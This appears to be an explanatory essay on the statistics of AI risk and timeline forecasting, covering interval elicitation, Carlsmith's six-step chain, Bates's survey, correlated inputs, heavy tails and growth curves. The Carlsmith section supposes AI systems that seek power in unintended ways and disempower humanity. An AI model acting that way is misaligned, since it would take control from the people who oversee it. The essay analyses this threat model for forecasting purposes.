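How people are asked for a range greatly affects how often it contains the truth. In the comparison where 39% of 80% intervals contained the truth, asking for the lower and upper bounds separately, each with 90% confidence, raised the figure to 57%. The two methods should give the same interval, so part of the overconfidence comes from how people respond to a request for a range. In the experiment that varied the order of the questions, asking for the middle percentiles first halved the misses from 16% to 8%,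 where the ideal was 2%.

Another method asks the expert for realistic low and high values and a best guess, and only then for the probability that the range contains the truth. In a study quoted in Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence*, this raised the hit rate of 80% intervals to 68%. It may work because people can judge an interval better after producing it. According to *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, people who had produced 90% intervals later estimated that these would contain the truth far less often, perhaps half the time.

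Haran divided the whole range of possible values into intervals and asked for the probability of each, which reduced overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it. For the doubling time, an expert could assign probabilities to less than 2 months, 2 to 4, 4 to 8, 8 to 16, and more than 16. The expert then has to consider the extremes and state how probable they are.

Practice with feedback also helps, but not enough. Two of Alpert and Raiffa's groups cut their miss rate from 39% to 23% after seeing one round of results and being asked to spread their extreme percentiles. In another study, four sessions cut the miss rate from 39% to 12%, which is still six times the correct rate of 2%.

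Anchoring is harder to fix, and warning people about it seems to do little. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) found that a warning did not change the effect in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*. A modeller can instead collect each expert's estimate before showing them anyone else's, and record which inputs come from earlier models. Keeping disagreements visible also helps. Kwa noted that his colleague David Rein would start the automation range at 2.1 instead of 1.5, so anyone with the code can run both versions and see how much the date changes.

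## Chains of probabilities and dependence between inputs

Many estimates of catastrophe combine their inputs by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or strategy, and that make plans and understand how power would help them. He split one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

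| Step, given all the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
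| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and thought he would add a percentage point or two for routes that skip a step. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10% but gave no new numbers for the steps. Modest changes to two steps are enough to double the product. If the chance that safe systems are much harder to build rises from 40% to 60%, and the chance of disempowerment from 40% to 55%, the result is 10.6%.

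### The multiple-stage objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that people who split an event into many steps usually arrive at too low a probability, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His main complaint, quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that forecasters don't properly imagine the earlier steps having happened when they estimate the later ones. His example is Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's run for the Republican nomination. Yudkowsky suspects that when Silver judged whether Trump could collect enough delegates in the spring, Silver pictured the weak candidate he expected instead of one who had already got that far.

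Carlsmith cites this objection and adds two more. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so each extra step tends to lower the result. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, while ten at 99% give 90%. The catastrophe could also happen without one of the listed steps, so the product is a lower bound.

He replies that some events do need many things to go wrong, and that merging the steps can hide this. He also tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives just under 5%. This is a weak check, because he chose the numbers to be consistent with the original six and admits that he had got used to thinking in those terms. He gives better evidence that he took the earlier steps into account when he writes that the probability of a trillion-dollar failure "goes up a lot" once he supposes that companies have strong incentives to build these systems and that unsafe ones look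 attractive.

Multiplying correctly estimated conditional probabilities gives exactly the probability that all the steps happen, so the multiplication itself is not the problem. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that listing alternatives can produce the opposite error, an overestimate. A modeller who lists twenty mutually exclusive routes to disaster and gives each 2% gets a total of 40%. If the right figure for each was 0.5%, the total should have been 10%, but 2% may have looked reasonable for any single route.

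### From the Fermi paradox to AI risk

Another dispute is about what happens when each probability in the chain is replaced with a distribution. It began with the Fermi paradox, the apparent conflict between the enormous number of stars and the lack of any sign of other civilisations. Astronomers often estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying factors such as the share of planets that develop life. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the paradox comes from using a single number for each factor.

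"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simple example with nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, which are multiplied to give the chance of intelligent life around a given star. If every factor is 0.1, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of an empty galaxy would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when each factor is drawn at random from its range, 21% of simulated galaxies are empty.

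The average number of civilisations is still 100 in the random version, but the median is only about 9, because a few runs have very large numbers and many have almost none. All the stars in a run share the same unknown chance of life, so a tiny chance applies to every star in that run.

Sandberg and colleagues used distributions based on current science and got a mean of 27 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy and a median of 0.32. The expected number was below one in 52% of runs. They also tried a method that needed no judgments of their own, picking a published estimate at random for each factor, so one run might combine numbers from several researchers. With this method, the expected number was below one in 30% of runs.

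In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates applied this mixing method to Carlsmith's model. Bates had looked for models that assign probabilities to the steps leading to an AI catastrophe, and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews that reused it. Bates then surveyed 42 people from the AI risk community to get new probabilities for six similar steps, assuming that someone invents AI with general human-level abilities.

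Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which took one person's answer to the first question, perhaps another person's to the second, and so on. About half the runs had a risk below 3%, while about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the runs. (The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. Bates applied the same idea to odds, which makes little difference when probabilities are small.)

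Bates argues that people underestimate how much one unlikely step lowers the probability of a whole chain. If one step has a 10% chance, the chain can't have more than a 10% chance, however likely the other steps are. Bates concludes that the risk is almost ten times lower than most experts think.

### Uncertainty alone does not lower the probability

The drop to 1.6% comes from the choice of average. Suppose a chain has two steps, each with a probability that is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. If the steps are independent, the product is equally likely to be 0.04, 0.16, 0.16 or 0.64. The median is 0.16, but the mean is 0.25, which is 0.5 × 0.5. With six such steps, the median is 0.4% and the mean is 1.6%, which is 0.5⁶.

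This holds for any independent inputs, because the mean of their product equals the product of their means. Widening the distributions without changing their means lowers the median of the product and leaves its mean unchanged.

The mean is the right figure for someone who wants to know how likely a catastrophe is. If half of 1,000 planets have a 20% risk and the other half have a 0.2% risk, about 101 of them will suffer a catastrophe. A person who doesn't know which kind of planet they live on should therefore put the risk at about 10%. The geometric mean is 2%, which would imply only 20 catastrophes.

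The ordinary mean of Bates's simulations was about 9.6%, lower than 18.7% because Bates had averaged the odds of the survey answers, which gives extra weight to answers close to 0% or 100%. Both the drop from 18.7% to 9.6% and the further drop to 1.6% therefore come from switching between kinds of average. Each simulated run combines answers that perhaps nobody would endorse as a whole, so the runs are unlike several people's overall predictions, which some forecasters prefer to pool by averaging odds.

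The method works for the Fermi paradox because Sandberg and colleagues wanted the probability that none of 100 billion stars has a civilisation, which can't be calculated from the average number of civilisations alone. Carlsmith, by contrast, wanted the probability that one event will happen on one planet, which is the average risk.

Bates's distribution can still be useful. If half the plausible combinations of answers imply a risk below 3% and a few imply more than 50%, a funder may want to pay for research that shows which combinations are right. Bates recommends such research, and the recommendation doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure.

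### When the steps rise and fall together

All these calculations treat the inputs as independent. For two inputs that are not, the mean of the product has an extra term:

mean of product = product of means + correlation × standard deviation of one × standard deviation of the other

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when high values of one input tend to come with low values of the other. In the two-step example, each probability has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If their correlation is 0.8, the mean product is 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.32.

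Longer chains are much more sensitive to dependence between steps. Suppose that all six steps depend on one fact, such as how hard it is to control advanced AI, so that their probabilities are equally likely to be all 0.2 or all 0.8. The product is almost zero in the first case and 26% in the second, so its mean is 13%. That is about eight times the 1.6% for independent steps, although each step's average probability is still 0.5.

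Yudkowsky describes the same effect in his complaint about conditional probabilities. If there is a 50% chance that two steps each have probability 0.8 and a 50% chance that each has probability 0.2, the first step has a 50% chance of happening. If it happens, the probability that both values are 0.8 rises to 80%. The second step then has a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the chance of both steps is 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34. A forecaster who forgets to update multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 and gets 0.25. A forecaster who has already updated should not also add a correlation, because that would count the shared cause twice.

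Bates calls the mixing method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In response to criticism, Bates multiplied each survey respondent's own six answers together instead of mixing them, and the mean risk rose from about 9.6% to about 17.3%. Some respondents had skipped questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but most of the difference probably comes from respondents who gave high answers throughout.

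Whether to keep each person's answers together depends on why those answers are similar. If someone gives high probabilities throughout because of one correct belief about how AI works, their answers will tend to be right together, and mixing them with other people's loses that information. If they just tend to give high numbers whatever the question, the similarity is not evidence about AI.

Carlsmith found a similar effect in his own tests. He got about 1% using low estimates for every step and about 40% using high ones. Sampling each step from a range gave a narrower spread, because few runs draw all low or all high values. He noted that the sampling missed some correlations, so the true uncertainty may be closer to the wider range.

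Dependence between inputs does not always have a large effect. Sandberg and colleagues examined two reasons why the factors in their equation might be linked, the spread of life between planets and gamma-ray bursts that could affect many planets. They found only modest changes.

### Correlation in the toy model

In a timelines model, dependence between inputs mainly changes the spread of the forecast. The toy model's doubling time and number of doublings are independent, but both could be high for the same reason. If current AI systems lack something important, such as the ability to learn on the job, progress may slow and AI may also need a longer time horizon before it can replace programmers.

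| Correlation between the number of doublings and the logarithm of the doubling time | Mean (months) | Standard deviation (months) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 36 | 14 |
| 0 | 39 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 41 | 27 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the 90% interval widens from 14–78 months to about 11–91.

The correlation could also be negative. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Kokotajlo tried replacing his preferred curve for time horizons with plain exponential growth and a doubling time of about four months. The model put the Automated Coder in 2030, but he doubted that he should have kept his other inputs fixed, because changing the curve also changed how he interpreted time horizons. He was particularly unsure what horizon the milestone would require. If horizons are doubling quickly partly because each doubling adds less real ability, AI will need more doublings to reach the milestone.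 In that case, a modeller who shortens the doubling time without raising the threshold would get a date that is too early.

### How to draw correlated inputs

Modellers often describe dependence with a rank correlation. They replace each value with its position when the draws are sorted from smallest to largest, then calculate the correlation between the positions. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the values, so the doubling time has the same rank correlation with the threshold as with the number of doublings. A few extreme draws also affect a rank correlation less than an ordinary one.

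To produce correlated draws, the computer can use a copula, a rule for how the percentiles of different inputs go together. Each input keeps the distribution that the modeller chose for it. The most common type, the Gaussian copula, borrows its pattern of dependence from the bell curve. For a correlation of 0.5 in the toy model, it works as follows:

1. Draw two independent values, x and y, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
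2. Calculate z = 0.5x + 0.87y, which has a correlation of 0.5 with x. (The 0.87 is the square root of 1 − 0.5², and keeps the standard deviation of z at 1.)
3. Find the percentiles of x and z on the bell curve.
4. Use the percentile of x to look up the doubling time, and the percentile of z to look up the threshold.

In the earlier single-run example, the random numbers 0.80 and 0.30 gave a doubling time of 7.1 months, a threshold of 192 hours and a result of 43 months. On the bell curve, those numbers correspond to x = 0.84 and y = −0.52, so z is about −0.03, close to the middle. The doubling time is still 7.1 months, but the threshold rises to about 380 hours and the result to 50 months.

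Few experts can say whether a correlation should be 0.3 or 0.6. It is easier to estimate how likely the threshold is to be above its median if the doubling time is above its own median. Under a Gaussian copula, a probability of two in three corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, or a rank correlation of 0.48.

The copula also determines how often extreme values occur together. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.5, when the doubling time is in its slowest 1%, the threshold is in its highest 1% about 13% of the time. Other copulas with the same rank correlation can link the extremes more strongly. Modellers have no data for choosing between them, because there are no repeated observations of how long AI takes to replace programmers.

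### Shared causes and Bayesian networks

Putting the shared cause into the model is often clearer than setting a correlation. A modeller who thinks one missing ability would both slow progress and raise the threshold can include a yes-or-no variable for whether AI systems lack it, and give the two inputs different distributions in each case. Readers can then dispute the cause, which is easier than disputing a correlation of 0.5.

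A Bayesian network extends this idea to many variables. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. No variable can cause itself, even indirectly, so a modeller who wants feedback has to include a separate copy of each variable for each time period.

Cyberattacks are a natural use, because an attack has several stages and AI may help with more than one of them. Suppose that an attacker has a 30% chance of having a highly capable AI system. With it, the attacker has a 40% chance of breaking into a company's network and, once inside, a 50% chance of stealing valuable data. Without it, the chances are 10% and 20%. The probability of a theft is therefore:

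0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 7.4%

A modeller who ignored the shared cause would multiply the average probability of a break-in, 19%, by the average probability of data theft, 29%, and get 5.5%. The network gives a higher answer because a successful break-in is evidence that the attacker has the AI system. A break-in raises the probability that the attacker has the system from 30% to 63%, which in turn raises the probability of theft from 29% to 39%.

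These numbers are invented, and a real model would need evidence for each. The tables also grow quickly, since a yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities. Modellers usually keep the number of arrows small, and leaving out an arrow means assuming that one variable does not directly affect another.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) drew a large map of this kind for the debate about AI catastrophe, showing how disputed claims about AI progress and safety relate to one another. Bates expected MTAIR to produce much better numbers than the survey and recommended using the survey's numbers only until MTAIR's were available. Such a map can help even before anyone adds numbers, because it shows which steps share a cause.

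### Short timelines and fast takeoff

Correlations between inputs affect one of the AI Futures Model's most important conclusions. According to the AI Futures Project, the model's builders correlated the inputs for how quickly AI improves at coding with those for how quickly it improves at research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. Coding ability largely determines when the Automated Coder arrives, while research taste matters most for takeoff, the period from that arrival to superintelligence. Some other inputs affect both periods directly because they determine how much automation speeds up research.

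As a result, runs in which AI automates coding early also tend to have a fast takeoff. The builders measure the potential for a fast takeoff by comparing how long successive doublings of AI's effect on research speed would take if only research taste were improving. With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In 17% of all runs, each doubling takes less than about 70% as long as the last, which is faster than in the median case of the older AI 2027 model. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, in 2027, that share is 35%.

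A reader who saw the two forecasts separately could easily miss this and multiply the chance of a superhuman coder in 2027 by 17%, which would give only about half the model's probability that both happen. The combination is especially worrying for someone planning safety work, since it leaves little time both before and after AI automates coding.

Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is right. If AI takes longer to automate coding, companies will have far more computing power by then. He also expects the first methods that succeed to use computing power inefficiently, which would leave a lot of room for quick improvement. Part of him therefore thinks takeoff should be extremely fast if timelines are long.

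The two arguments are compatible, because one fact about AI could make both periods short while a growing stock of computing power makes late takeoffs faster. Which effect is stronger is still unknown, and the answer matters for planning. If the builders' correlation is right, a late Automated Coder makes a slower takeoff more likely. If Kokotajlo's alternative is right, a late arrival would give people more years to prepare but possibly only months to react once takeoff begins.

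## Extreme values, averages and the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work

People who fund safety work want to know how much good their money does on average. If a model input spans several orders of magnitude, a handful of extreme runs can determine that average.

Suppose a programme's benefit has a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval of 0.01 to 100, in any unit. The median is 1, but the mean is about 50, and 92% of draws fall below the mean. Half of the mean comes from the 0.26% of draws above roughly 2,500.

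The gap follows from the formula for a lognormal's mean:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the quantity's natural logarithm, about 2.8 in this example. Because the formula squares σ, the mean rises very quickly as the range widens. An interval of 0.005 to 200 has the same median of 1 but a mean of about 180, and few experts could say which of the two ranges is right.

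### Why simulated averages are unstable

A simulation with 1,000 runs will contain, on average, two or three of the extreme draws that account for half the mean. About 8% of such simulations contain none, and their averages are typically around 25 or lower. About one in ten of all 1,000-run simulations includes a draw above 33,000, which alone adds at least 33 to the average.

The table shows how fast the problem grows. All four distributions are lognormal with a median of 1.

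| 90% interval | Mean | Share of draws that supply half the mean | Runs needed for a typical error of 10% in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 1.1 | 34% | 20 |
| 0.1 to 10 | 2.7 | 8% | 600 |
| 0.01 to 100 | 50 | 0.26% | 250,000 |
| 0.001 to 1,000 | 6,800 | 0.0013% | 4.6 billion |

A modeller can avoid the sampling problem by calculating the mean with a formula, or by drawing extreme values more often than the distribution would produce them and giving each one less weight. Neither method helps if the assumed distribution has the wrong tail.

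Medians are much more stable than means, and they are also better suited to timelines models, in which some runs may never reach the milestone. When a fifth of the toy model's runs never reach it, a modeller can get a finite mean only by giving those runs an arbitrary number. Recording "never" as 50 years gives a mean of 151 months, and recording it as 100 years gives 271 months, but the median doesn't change.

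But the median can be useless for spending decisions. A programme that achieves nothing in 97% of runs has a median benefit of zero, however much it achieves in the other 3%. Cost-effectiveness models therefore have to use means.

### The dismal theorem

Some distributions have no finite mean, so a simulated average never settles down, however many runs the modeller does. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate change might pose a problem of this kind. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called his result the dismal theorem. It concerns how much people today should give up to provide one certain extra unit of consumption in the distant future. The argument has four steps:

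1. An extra unit is worth more to people who have less. Weitzman makes its value proportional to 1/C^η, where C is future consumption as a fraction of today's and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, the unit is worth 4 times as much when consumption halves and 10,000 times as much when it falls to 1%.
2. If the logarithm of C follows a bell curve with a known spread, extreme collapses are so improbable that the unit's average value is finite.
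3. Nobody knows the spread, so people have to estimate it from limited data. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a Student's t-distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has fatter tails.
4. In those tails, the probability of a collapse falls more slowly than the value of an extra unit rises. The average is therefore infinite, and no finite amount of data changes that.

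To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor under consumption. He bases it on how much people would pay for a small reduction in the risk of death, which he estimates very roughly at 100 times annual consumption per unit of risk. With η at 2, that gives a floor of about 1% of today's consumption. For the survival of civilisation the figure might be 1,000, which would lower the floor to 0.1% and make an extra unit of consumption in the worst case worth a million times its value today, instead of 10,000 times. The theorem is that the average grows without limit as people place a higher value on survival.

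William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and he developed the reply in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He objected first to the assumption that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. On that assumption, people should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth were 1 in 10^1,000,000. In practice, societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

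He also argued that evidence can limit the tail. Ice-core records suggest that doubling carbon dioxide would cause at most about 12°C of warming, and any such limit rules out an infinite expected loss. National accounts for 188 countries since 1950 show many economic disasters, but the worst are too rare to make the expected loss infinite at normal levels of risk aversion. Finally, the theorem does not include the effects of policy. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would not affect what people should do, however much they added to the expected loss.

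Nordhaus suggests a test that works for any Monte Carlo model, which is to include rarer and rarer events and see whether the answer settles. For the lognormal from 0.01 to 100, the mean is 16 without the top 1% of draws, 31 without the top 0.1% and 41 without the top 0.01%. The mean converges on 50, but slowly. If the answer is still climbing at the end of the test, the modeller should not trust the simulated mean.

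Weitzman had answered the first version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that the infinity is easy to remove by changing the utility function or cutting off the tail, but argued that the answer is then a large finite number that depends on "obscure details" of how the modeller removed it. Nordhaus's objections do not refute this part of the argument, and it is stronger for AI. Nordhaus could use ice cores and national accounts, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. He himself named "robotic enslavement" among the other dangers that justify paying careful attention to tails.

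### From money to research

A cost-effectiveness model of AI safety work estimates how much research a given amount of money funds, how much that research lowers the risk of catastrophe, and how much future value the lower risk protects. Models built for the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, cover only the first of these.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One unit is a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI resist inputs designed to fool it. In the simplest example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would then work on robustness for 58 years instead of on something irrelevant to safety. The expected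 benefit is 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 quality-adjusted research years per student, so the program produces 11.6 for $200,000, or 58 per $1 million.

The full model also multiplies by each participant's ability, the relevance of their topic, their productivity, their chance of staying in the field and a discount for later work. It subtracts what they would have done without the programme.

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
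|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Pay a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Pay a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

In the model, one year of a scientist's time produces 84 research years because the modellers assume that the scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher and works on a topic ten times as relevant as robustness, which gives 100 before small discounts. Students get no such boost to their ability. The comparison between the stipends and paying a scientist therefore depends on a single guess about the scientist's ability. If the scientist were average, paying one would yield about 17 research years per $1 million,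 and the stipends would look twenty times as good as paying a scientist instead of twice as good.

For the student programmes, the discount rate has the largest effect on the totals. The model treats research as 20% less valuable for each year of delay, so work done ten years from now counts for about 11% of its value. Discounting, lower productivity and people leaving the field together cut the figure for stipends from 18,000 research years per $1 million to 340. The ranking is less sensitive to the discount rate because most of the programmes produce researchers at about the same time. The student group is an exception because it includes PhD students who can start sooner. It ranks first if the discount rate is very high and ties for last if the rate is very low.

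The relevance of different topics is even harder to settle. According to *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, two plausible views of it could lead to estimates of a programme's impact that differ by a factor of 1,000. The modellers say that most of their inputs are first-pass guesses made after "a short moment of thought".

The Center's companion model of programmes for professionals shows how assuming a small effect can produce a large estimate. It estimates that a $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference produces 150 research years, or 29,000 per $1 million. About 300 people attend, so this is half a research year per person. The model assumes only a very slight shift in what they study, but the shift lasts for years and the event costs about $15 per person. A reader who went through the code was surprised that a social event could have such a large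 effect.

### From research to the value of the future

The next step is to estimate how much the research lowers risk. Dividing the whole field's effect by the number of researchers probably overstates how much a new researcher adds. Suppose 1,000 researchers together lower the risk by 10 percentage points, an average of 0.01 points each. If every doubling of the field, starting from one person, lowers the risk by the same amount, the next researcher lowers it by 0.0014 points, about a seventh of the average.

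In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities built a model that covers the last two links. It compares work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe) with work on global health and animal welfare. Each run randomly draws the inputs, and then whether the project works, does nothing or backfires. Under the model's placeholder values, a multibillion-dollar project on AI misalignment has a 97.3% chance of no effect, a 1.9% chance of lowering existential risk and a 0.8% chance of raising it.

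By default, the model stops counting after 1,000 years and limits the population to what Earth can support. Users can extend the period, and people then settle other star systems at a constant speed in every direction. Rethink Priorities found that the speed of this expansion and the time until extinction affected the result most. The settled volume grows with the cube of the distance travelled, so doubling the speed multiplies the number of future life-years by 8. Doubling the time until extinction multiplies it by 16, because life-years also accumulate for twice as long. A tenfold range for the time until extinction therefore becomes a ten-thousandfold range for the value of the future.

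This makes the average extremely unstable. Suppose the benefit or harm of the AI project, when it has any effect, follows that lognormal distribution. The average over all runs is then about 0.54, but with 150,000 runs the typical error is about 1.1, twice as large. If the largest draw comes from a run in which the project backfires, the average may be negative. Rethink Priorities saw this in its model, which also uses 150,000 runs. With a long future, the expected value swung between positive and negative from one simulation to the next and settled only after billions of runs.

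After that many runs, existential-risk projects came out far ahead of the others in expected value. Rethink Priorities doesn't treat this ranking as reliable, because the high values come from a few scenarios with enormous populations that nobody can rule out. The inputs are also independent of each other, and the group warns that the result could become "massively negative" if projects are more likely to backfire in futures where people expand quickly. Other assumptions about population can also change the ranking. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) uses standard models of population growth to dispute the claim that preventing extinction should be the top priority for anyone who values present and future people equally.

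### The optimizer's curse

Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one in a list is likely to be too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. A programme can rank first because it is good or because its estimate happens to be too high, and choosing the top one selects for both.

Suppose a funder compares ten programmes whose true benefits average 10 with a standard deviation of 5. The funder's estimate of each programme's benefit has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. On average, the highest estimate is about 27, but the true benefit of that programme is only about 13.

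The Bayesian correction pulls each estimate towards what the funder would have expected before seeing it:

corrected estimate = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

The weight w is the variance of the true benefits divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) Here w = 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2, so an estimate of 27 becomes 10 + 0.2 × 17 = 13.4. Estimates based on better evidence are corrected less. If another programme has an estimate of 18 and its error has a standard deviation of only 2, w is 0.86 and the corrected figure is about 17, so the funder should prefer it to the programme that scored 27.

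When quantities vary by orders of magnitude, the same correction applies to their logarithms and is much larger. Suppose the funder believes that 90% of programmes are between a tenth and ten times as good as the typical one, and that a model's estimates can be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. If the model rates a programme as 1,000 times as good as the typical one, the corrected median is only about 4 times as good.

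The Center's conference social is an obvious candidate for this correction. It had by far the highest score of any programme in either model, and that score depends on a tiny effect that nobody measured. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* applies similar reasoning to time. Forecasts become more uncertain the further ahead they reach, so a Bayesian may give less weight to longer-term estimates.

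The correction needs a prior, and the choice of prior can determine the result. A funder who assumes that no programme can be much more than ten times as good as the typical one will reject nearly any evidence of an exceptional programme. A funder with a fatter-tailed prior will correct much less. As in Weitzman's problem, the outcomes in dispute are too rare for data to settle the disagreement.

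### Whether to act on rare draws

A funder might accept every number in a model and still hesitate to act on an average that comes from a fraction of a percent of runs. The usual argument for acting on it is that ignoring a small chance treats it as zero. Weitzman argues that people were right to worry about nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, even though none occurred.

Expected value is also a good guide across many independent gambles. If each of 1,000 projects has its own 0.26% chance of a huge success, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds. Existential-risk projects aren't independent in this way if their value depends on the same unknown fact, such as whether people can ever settle other star systems. If people can't, every project loses most of its calculated value at once.

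The probabilities are also in doubt. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but the chance of an extremely large future population depends on the distribution a modeller chose for an input. Rethink Priorities warns that a distribution can give people false confidence that they have accounted for their ignorance, when they have replaced it with something fairly arbitrary. The decision also depends on how heavily someone weighs harm. If any effect the AI project has is 70% likely to be good and 30% likely to be harmful, someone who gives harm 2.5 times as much weight as an equal benefit would reject the project, however large the future is.

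Some of the case for safety work doesn't depend on the far future. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, lowering its probability from 10% to 9.9% saves 8 million lives on average. At a cost of $10 billion, that is $1,250 per life. This estimate depends on whether $10 billion would really lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, not on speeds of expansion or dates of extinction.

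## Choosing a curve to extrapolate, and the dispute over AI 2027

A forecast date depends on the formula as well as the inputs. The toy model assumes that the time horizon doubles at a constant pace until AI reaches the threshold. If progress speeds up or stalls, the date can be years off even if the modeller has today's doubling time right. Doubt about which equations belong in a model is called structural uncertainty, and widening the input ranges does not account for it.

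### Three growth curves

In the formulas below, H is the horizon after t months, H0 is the horizon now and T0 is the current doubling time. An exponential curve has a constant doubling time:

H = H0 × 2^(t/T0)

A logistic curve starts out almost exponential and then levels off at a ceiling, L:

H = L / (1 + (L/H0 − 1) × 2^(−t/T0))

A superexponential curve has doubling times that shrink. Many formulas do this, and the one behind the dispute over AI 2027 makes each doubling take a fraction α less time than the last. The first doubling takes T0 months, the second T0(1 − α), the third T0(1 − α)², and so on. Adding up the series gives:

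time for n doublings = (T0/α) × (1 − (1 − α)^n)

As n grows, (1 − α)^n shrinks towards zero, so the total can never exceed T0/α. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after T0/α months. Solving for the horizon gives:

H = H0 × (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With the toy model's medians and an α of 0.1, the limit is 50 months. The 7.06 doublings needed to reach 400 hours take 26 months instead of 35.

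| Months from now | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling of 100 hours | Superexponential, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 34 minutes | 35 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 0 | 3 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 12 | 16 hours | 14 hours | 18 hours |
| 24 | 84 hours | 46 hours | 222 hours |
| 36 | 441 hours | 82 hours | 13,000 hours |
| 50 | 3,072 hours | 97 hours | infinite |

From a year ago to a year from now, the three curves stay within about 30% of each other. Two years after that, the highest is about 160 times the lowest.

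METR's real measurements leave the same ambiguity. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and could hardly tell the fits apart. By 2030, one curve gives an infinite time horizon and the other gives one of a few months.

The ceiling of a logistic curve is also hard to estimate from the data until growth has clearly slowed. The AI 2027 team assumed a ceiling of about 2.0 when it fitted a logistic curve to RE-Bench scores. The best score so far was about 0.6, and the team put the best human at 1.5. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit implied that AI had almost reached it already. Nobody in the dispute believed that result, but the team's forecast still depended largely on the assumed ceiling, since a ceiling of 1.4 would have meant that AI never matches the best human.

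### World output and the year 2047

An earlier forecast with an infinite endpoint comes from economics. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, modelled gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Leaving out random shocks and a term for depreciation, the model is:

growth rate = s × Y^B

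Y is world product, and s and B are constants. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is positive. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. AI 2027's superexponential curve follows the same equation, with a B of about 0.15.

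Roodman's plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), describes 10,000 simulated histories that begin in 10,000 BCE. The historical record stays mostly between the simulations' 40th and 60th percentiles. When the simulation starts from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The model's probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

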